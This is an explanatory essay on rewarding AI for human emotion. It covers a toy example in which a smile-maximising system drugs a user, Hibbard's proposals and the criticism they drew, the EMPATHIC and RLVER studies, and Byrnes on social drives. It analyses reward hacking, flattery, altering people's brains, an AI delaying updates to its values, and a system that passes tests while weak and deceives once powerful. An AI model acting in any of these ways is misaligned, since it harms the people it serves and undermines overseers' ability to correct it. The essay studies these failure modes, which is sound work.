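Suppose a system can do one of three things for the colleague who said she was fine. The table gives invented scores for how much each action would improve her life and how much it would make her smile.

| Action | Effect on her wellbeing | Smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Help with her problem | 5 | 5 |
| Flatter her | 1 | 8 |
| Give her a drug | −10 | 10 |

The system predicts every number in the table correctly, including the harm from the drug. If its reward is smiles and it picks the action with the highest reward, it gives her the drug. It uses its understanding of her only to predict the results of each action. A worse understanding would have been safer in this case, because if the system had wrongly predicted that the drug would produce only three smiles, it would have flattered her instead.

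Now suppose the developers use the same model of her wellbeing to calculate the reward. The system then helps her, although it knows no more than it did before. Good models of what people need are therefore very useful for alignment, provided that developers can use them to calculate the reward.

But the system still picks the action with the highest score. If the reward comes from an *estimate* of wellbeing, helping still wins among these three actions as long as each estimate is off by less than two points, because helping leads by four. Suppose the system later finds a way to alter her brain so that she sincerely reports a wonderful life. The true effect is −20, but the estimate is 12 because it comes from data on people with unaltered brains, so the system will alter her brain. The more actions a system can consider, the more likely it is to find one whose estimated effect is far too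 high.

Developers might also mix the two measures, perhaps because they want customers to be both well and visibly pleased. If *w* is the weight on smiles, the reward is

(1 − *w*) × wellbeing + *w* × smiles.

Helping always scores 5, flattery scores 1 + 7*w* and the drug scores −10 + 20*w*. The system helps her if *w* is below about 57%, flatters her between 57% and 85%, and drugs her above that. At a weight of 40%, it therefore helps her, but if it finds a fourth action with 100 smiles and a wellbeing of −50, that action scores 10 and beats helping. So a mixture that works for a weak system can fail when the system gains new options.

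The drug example shows what would happen if a system sought the highest reward, but a trained neural network may not seek reward at all. Training strengthens whatever tendencies earned reward in the situations that came up. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that researchers should not expect a trained system to seek reward for its own sake. If the system never had access to the drug in training and usually earned its smiles by helping, it might have learned to help, or it might have learned to flatter.

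### Happiness over a lifetime

In 2004, Hibbard's *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* replaced the hard-wired recognition in his earlier design with continual relearning. One process would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. Another would learn how to behave, and would be rewarded for the happiness that the first process recognised. Unhappiness would count for more than happiness, so that machines concentrated on the people who most needed help. The reward would keep counting people after they died, at the maximum level of unhappiness, so that machines had no motive to kill unhappy people.

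Yudkowsky thought the new design had the same fault, because a powerful machine rewarded for human agreement could make tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard disagreed, but by 2006 he had rejected hard-wired recognition and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article.

Another change concerned time. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, said that machines should value people's long-term life satisfaction over immediate pleasure. This helps with some drugs. Suppose helping the colleague produces five smiles every day, while the drug produces ten on the first day and two on each day after that. If the system values each day's smiles at a fraction *γ* of the previous day's, then over an unlimited future

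helping is worth 5 ÷ (1 − *γ*), and the drug is worth 10 + 2*γ* ÷ (1 − *γ*).

Helping is worth more whenever *γ* is above 0.625, so a patient system would help her even if it cared only about smiles. But if the drug made her smile ten times a day forever, it would be worth 10 ÷ (1 − *γ*), twice as much as helping, whatever the value of *γ*.

Robin Lee Powell raised this problem in an exchange with Hibbard (2006), saying that a machine could find the brain's pleasure centres, or its "satisfaction centers", and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that most people would not recognise this as life satisfaction, which they associate with love, activity, meaningful work and curious conversation. He said the machine would agree with them, and asked why it would do something to people that Powell could see they would not want. Powell replied that he cared about what people say they want, whereas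 Hibbard's machine cared only about what makes them happy.

Hibbard answered that people express their emotions partly through what they say. That does not fully answer the objection. A woman may want to finish a novel that makes her miserable, or to know the truth about her husband. A friend who cares about her might help her do either, but a machine that treated her wishes only as evidence of her happiness would have a reason to steer her away from both.

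Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that his 2001 proposal might lead AI to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. By then he listed an affiliation with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the new name of Yudkowsky's organisation. His remedy was to change who judges the future. In simplified form, the value of a possible future *F* is

*U*(*F*) = the average, over all people alive now, of the value that each person *as they are today* would give to *F*.

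The altered colleague might rate her life at 1, the highest possible value, but today she might rate that future at 0.1. If today she gives a rating of 0.7 to a future in which the system helps her, the system helps her. It gains nothing by changing her mind later, because it uses only the ratings she gives today.

This deals with one way of cheating and is an improvement on a reward for smiles. But the system has to predict how today's people would judge futures they have never imagined, so errors in its model of them can still mislead it. Hibbard says nobody could compute his equations exactly, so developers would have to approximate them.

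People's values also change, often for good reasons, and Hibbard asks whether anyone would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today. He therefore wants the machine to relearn people's values periodically. But a machine that pursues today's values might have a reason to delay or influence the next update, since the update could replace those values. Hibbard also sees a problem if a machine's values conflict with what its design requires, and he proposes avoiding this by having the machine model itself.

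### Training on emotional signals

Researchers have since trained systems on emotional signals, on a much smaller scale than Hibbard imagined. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used facial reactions to teach a task. They recorded the faces of people watching a program perform a task badly, then trained a neural network to estimate facts about the task from those faces, such as how good an event was or how much better one action was than the usual alternative.

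The network could rank events in the training task from recorded reactions. With live reactions, it improved the program's performance. It also transferred to a new setting, where it judged a robot arm's movements. These results are encouraging because people react without having to press a button or write instructions.

The framework treats facial expressions as evidence about the task, whereas Hibbard's 2001 machine would treat them as the goal. If viewers wince when a simulated car hits a wall, the network can learn that collisions are bad, and the program can then avoid collisions whether or not anyone is watching. This removes much of the incentive to produce smiles for their own sake, but some remains if the system keeps learning from live reactions. A robot that dropped a cup in a funny way might get a laugh, and if the network scored the laugh as approval, the robot would learn to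 drop more cups. People also scowl when they concentrate, so the network could score a difficult but successful move as a mistake.

*RLVER* (2025) is closer to the 2001 proposal because it makes emotion the reward. A program plays a user and scores how that user feels, and the researchers train a language model to raise the score. *RLVER* reports that a medium-sized model trained this way, without costly human labels, matched leading commercial models on the Sentient Benchmark, a test of emotional skill, and largely kept its general reasoning ability. The paper suggests that the same method could align models with other complex human goals wherever developers have a verifiable reward.

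Here "verifiable" means developers can check the score, but no one feels the emotion it describes. The same line of research produced both the simulated user and the benchmark, so a high score may partly reflect how well the model has learned to please that kind of simulator. The model kept its reasoning ability, which is a good sign but doesn't rule out gaming. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm chatbots also did well on standard tests, yet they agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

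A fair test for gaming would use people who were not part of the training and cases where being kind to users conflicts with winning their approval. For example, a simulated user might feel better when the model agrees that her sister is entirely to blame for a quarrel. Researchers could check whether training makes the model more likely to agree even when the user's own story suggests that the sister is only partly to blame. They could also ask real users a month later whether the model's advice helped. If the emotion score rose while these results got worse, the model would have learned something like flattery.

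### Knowing without caring

Many alignment researchers hold that a system's ability to understand people does not determine its goals. Rob Bensinger put this view in the title of a 2013 post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. A genie may know exactly what someone meant by a wish, but it will do what they meant only if it wants to.

*Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) records the same disagreement between Hibbard and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. Hibbard said that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed, but said that "capability does not imply motivation". He said that getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and act on them would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Hibbard thought this was too pessimistic, but admitted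 he had no proof of a solution.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a related argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train modern AI rather than writing its goals directly, so the goals may be only loosely related to what the training rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception and enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. People now understand evolution well, but this has not made them want as many descendants as possible.

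Understanding feelings does not logically require caring about them, and some experiments support this distinction. The "loving" vector changed how Claude responded to a frightened user, but Claude still recognised the fear. A chatbot trained on user approval learned which users to encourage to take drugs.

These experiments don't establish the stronger claim that training will usually produce dangerous goals. Unlike evolution, developers can test a system, look inside it and retrain it to correct what they find. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a system may pass every test while it is weak and behave differently once it is powerful, as the smile-maker did. That is possible, but it depends on what goals the system learned. The fact that understanding and caring are separate doesn't show how often systems will understand human feelings without caring about them.

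In the comments under *Magical Categories*, Bensinger accepted that a superintelligence would understand human values. But he argued that an earlier system might be smart enough to design a more powerful one but not to understand what people value. If developers reached that stage before solving the problem, it would probably be too late to ask an AI for help. Another commenter objected that Bensinger had assumed the system's goals were separate from everything else it learned, and argued that in a more natural design, moral sense would improve along with other abilities.

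Language models have made Bensinger's order of events look less likely, because by 2023 they could discuss moral questions sensibly but were still far from able to build their own successors. The commenter's objection is weaker, because better moral reasoning does not give a system moral goals, any more than studying the wine trade gives someone a taste for wine. If learning also revised the system's goals, it might improve them or make them worse.

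### Does a model that understands values make alignment easier?

Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that one part of the alignment problem had turned out easier than expected. Earlier writers on alignment had thought it would be very hard to specify what people value in a form a machine could use. Barnett said that GPT-4 could already judge everyday outcomes about as well as people could, and that developers could ask it questions and use its answers. He concluded that researchers should become somewhat more optimistic, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about people or that alignment was solved.

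Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the old argument. He said that he and his colleagues had always been talking about getting something into a system's preferences, which is different from getting it into the system's predictions. Barnett's supporters could answer that a system that judges outcomes well is useful regardless of what Yudkowsky and his colleagues meant in 2008.

The colleague's case supports part of each position. When the system was rewarded for smiles, it drugged her despite predicting her wellbeing perfectly, as Yudkowsky would expect. It helped her once developers put the wellbeing model in the reward, which they could not have done without such a model. Barnett is therefore right that the model matters, but how much it matters depends on whether its ratings stay accurate when another system searches for actions that score highly.

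Language models tend to reproduce an average observer's view of a situation, and they did badly at following the moods of particular people in conversation. If a language model supplied the reward for training another system, that system could get a higher reward by making someone's life look good to an average observer than by improving it. Asking the person would help only if the system could not influence their answers. Developers could also use several different judges and keep some out of training, so that a trick that worked on one would be less likely to work on all of them.

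A language model can also use its understanding of people without a separate judge. Its developers train it to produce the replies a kind and honest person would give, and to do this well it has to predict what such a person would notice and say. Its knowledge of kindness then directly shapes how it behaves. This is probably the best reason to think that language models have made alignment easier. But the same knowledge lets a model write convincing dialogue for a cruel character, and Claude appears to represent its own emotions in much the same way as any other speaker's. A model stays kind because its training selects one character over others, and that training can fail or change.

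### Built-in social drives

Steven Byrnes, who distinguished innate behaviours from learned emotion concepts, thinks that caring about people needs a separate mechanism from understanding them. In his account, some innate drives make other people's happiness pleasant to us and their distress unpleasant. He often points to people with psychopathic traits, who may understand others well and use that knowledge to exploit them. If learning about people were enough to make someone care about them, such cases would be hard to explain.

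Byrnes wants researchers to work out how these drives operate so that developers could build something similar into AI. He is mainly concerned with future systems that learn by trial and error, more like a brain than today's language models. In posts from late 2025, he distinguished a "sympathy reward", which people get from thinking that someone else is happy, from an "approval reward", which they get from thinking that others regard them well.

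He also criticised a recent proposal that resembles Hibbard's. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton suggested that AI agents should learn from rewards measured in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. If a reward made the agent behave badly, people's signs of concern could help to correct it. Byrnes replied that this left a technical alignment problem unsolved, because the agent could have reason to deceive or manipulate the people whose reactions it depended on. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to rewarding human agreement. Silver and Sutton's plan may still work while people can notice a bad reward and change it in time. It is reasonable to expect this with an AI fitness coach, but riskier with a system that can hide what it does.

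Human beings are good evidence that a brain can contain drives that lead to care. In 2003, Hibbard described how a baby's simple responses to warmth, milk and smiles grow into love for its mother as the baby learns more about her. Something in human development turns a response to these signals into concern for the person who gives them, so the child doesn't usually end up wanting a machine that supplies warmth and milk instead. An engineer who understood how this happens could try to reproduce it in an AI.

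Nobody yet knows how to build a sympathy drive into an AI system. Such a drive has to respond to the *belief* that someone is suffering, which in an artificial system would be a pattern somewhere in a trained network. Emotion vectors suggest that researchers can find such patterns, at least roughly. They could then try to lower a system's reward whenever it represented a user as distressed. But the system could raise its reward by relieving the distress, by avoiding distressed users, or by learning to represent them as calm. People do similar things when they cross the street to avoid a beggar or tell themselves that he is probably fine. Byrnes describes how sympathy can lead to dehumanisation, because it is more comfortable not to think of a sufferer as a person.

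A drive to win approval has different faults. People who want others to think well of them often behave decently even in private, because they imagine what a friend would say. But they also flatter, hide their mistakes and join in when their group mistreats someone. A system with a copy of this drive might behave well with decent users but badly with cruel ones.

Human care is also uneven. Most parents would do more to save their own child from a minor illness than to save a stranger's child from death. Hibbard called humans xenophobic and genocidal in the same article that proposed machines with a love for everybody, and he did not want to give superintelligence to minds with ordinary human emotions. Developers who copied human social drives would therefore have to decide which people should trigger those drives, and how strongly. In the 2012 dialogue, Hibbard said he was less worried about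 an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that accurately knew the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominated everyone else for their benefit.
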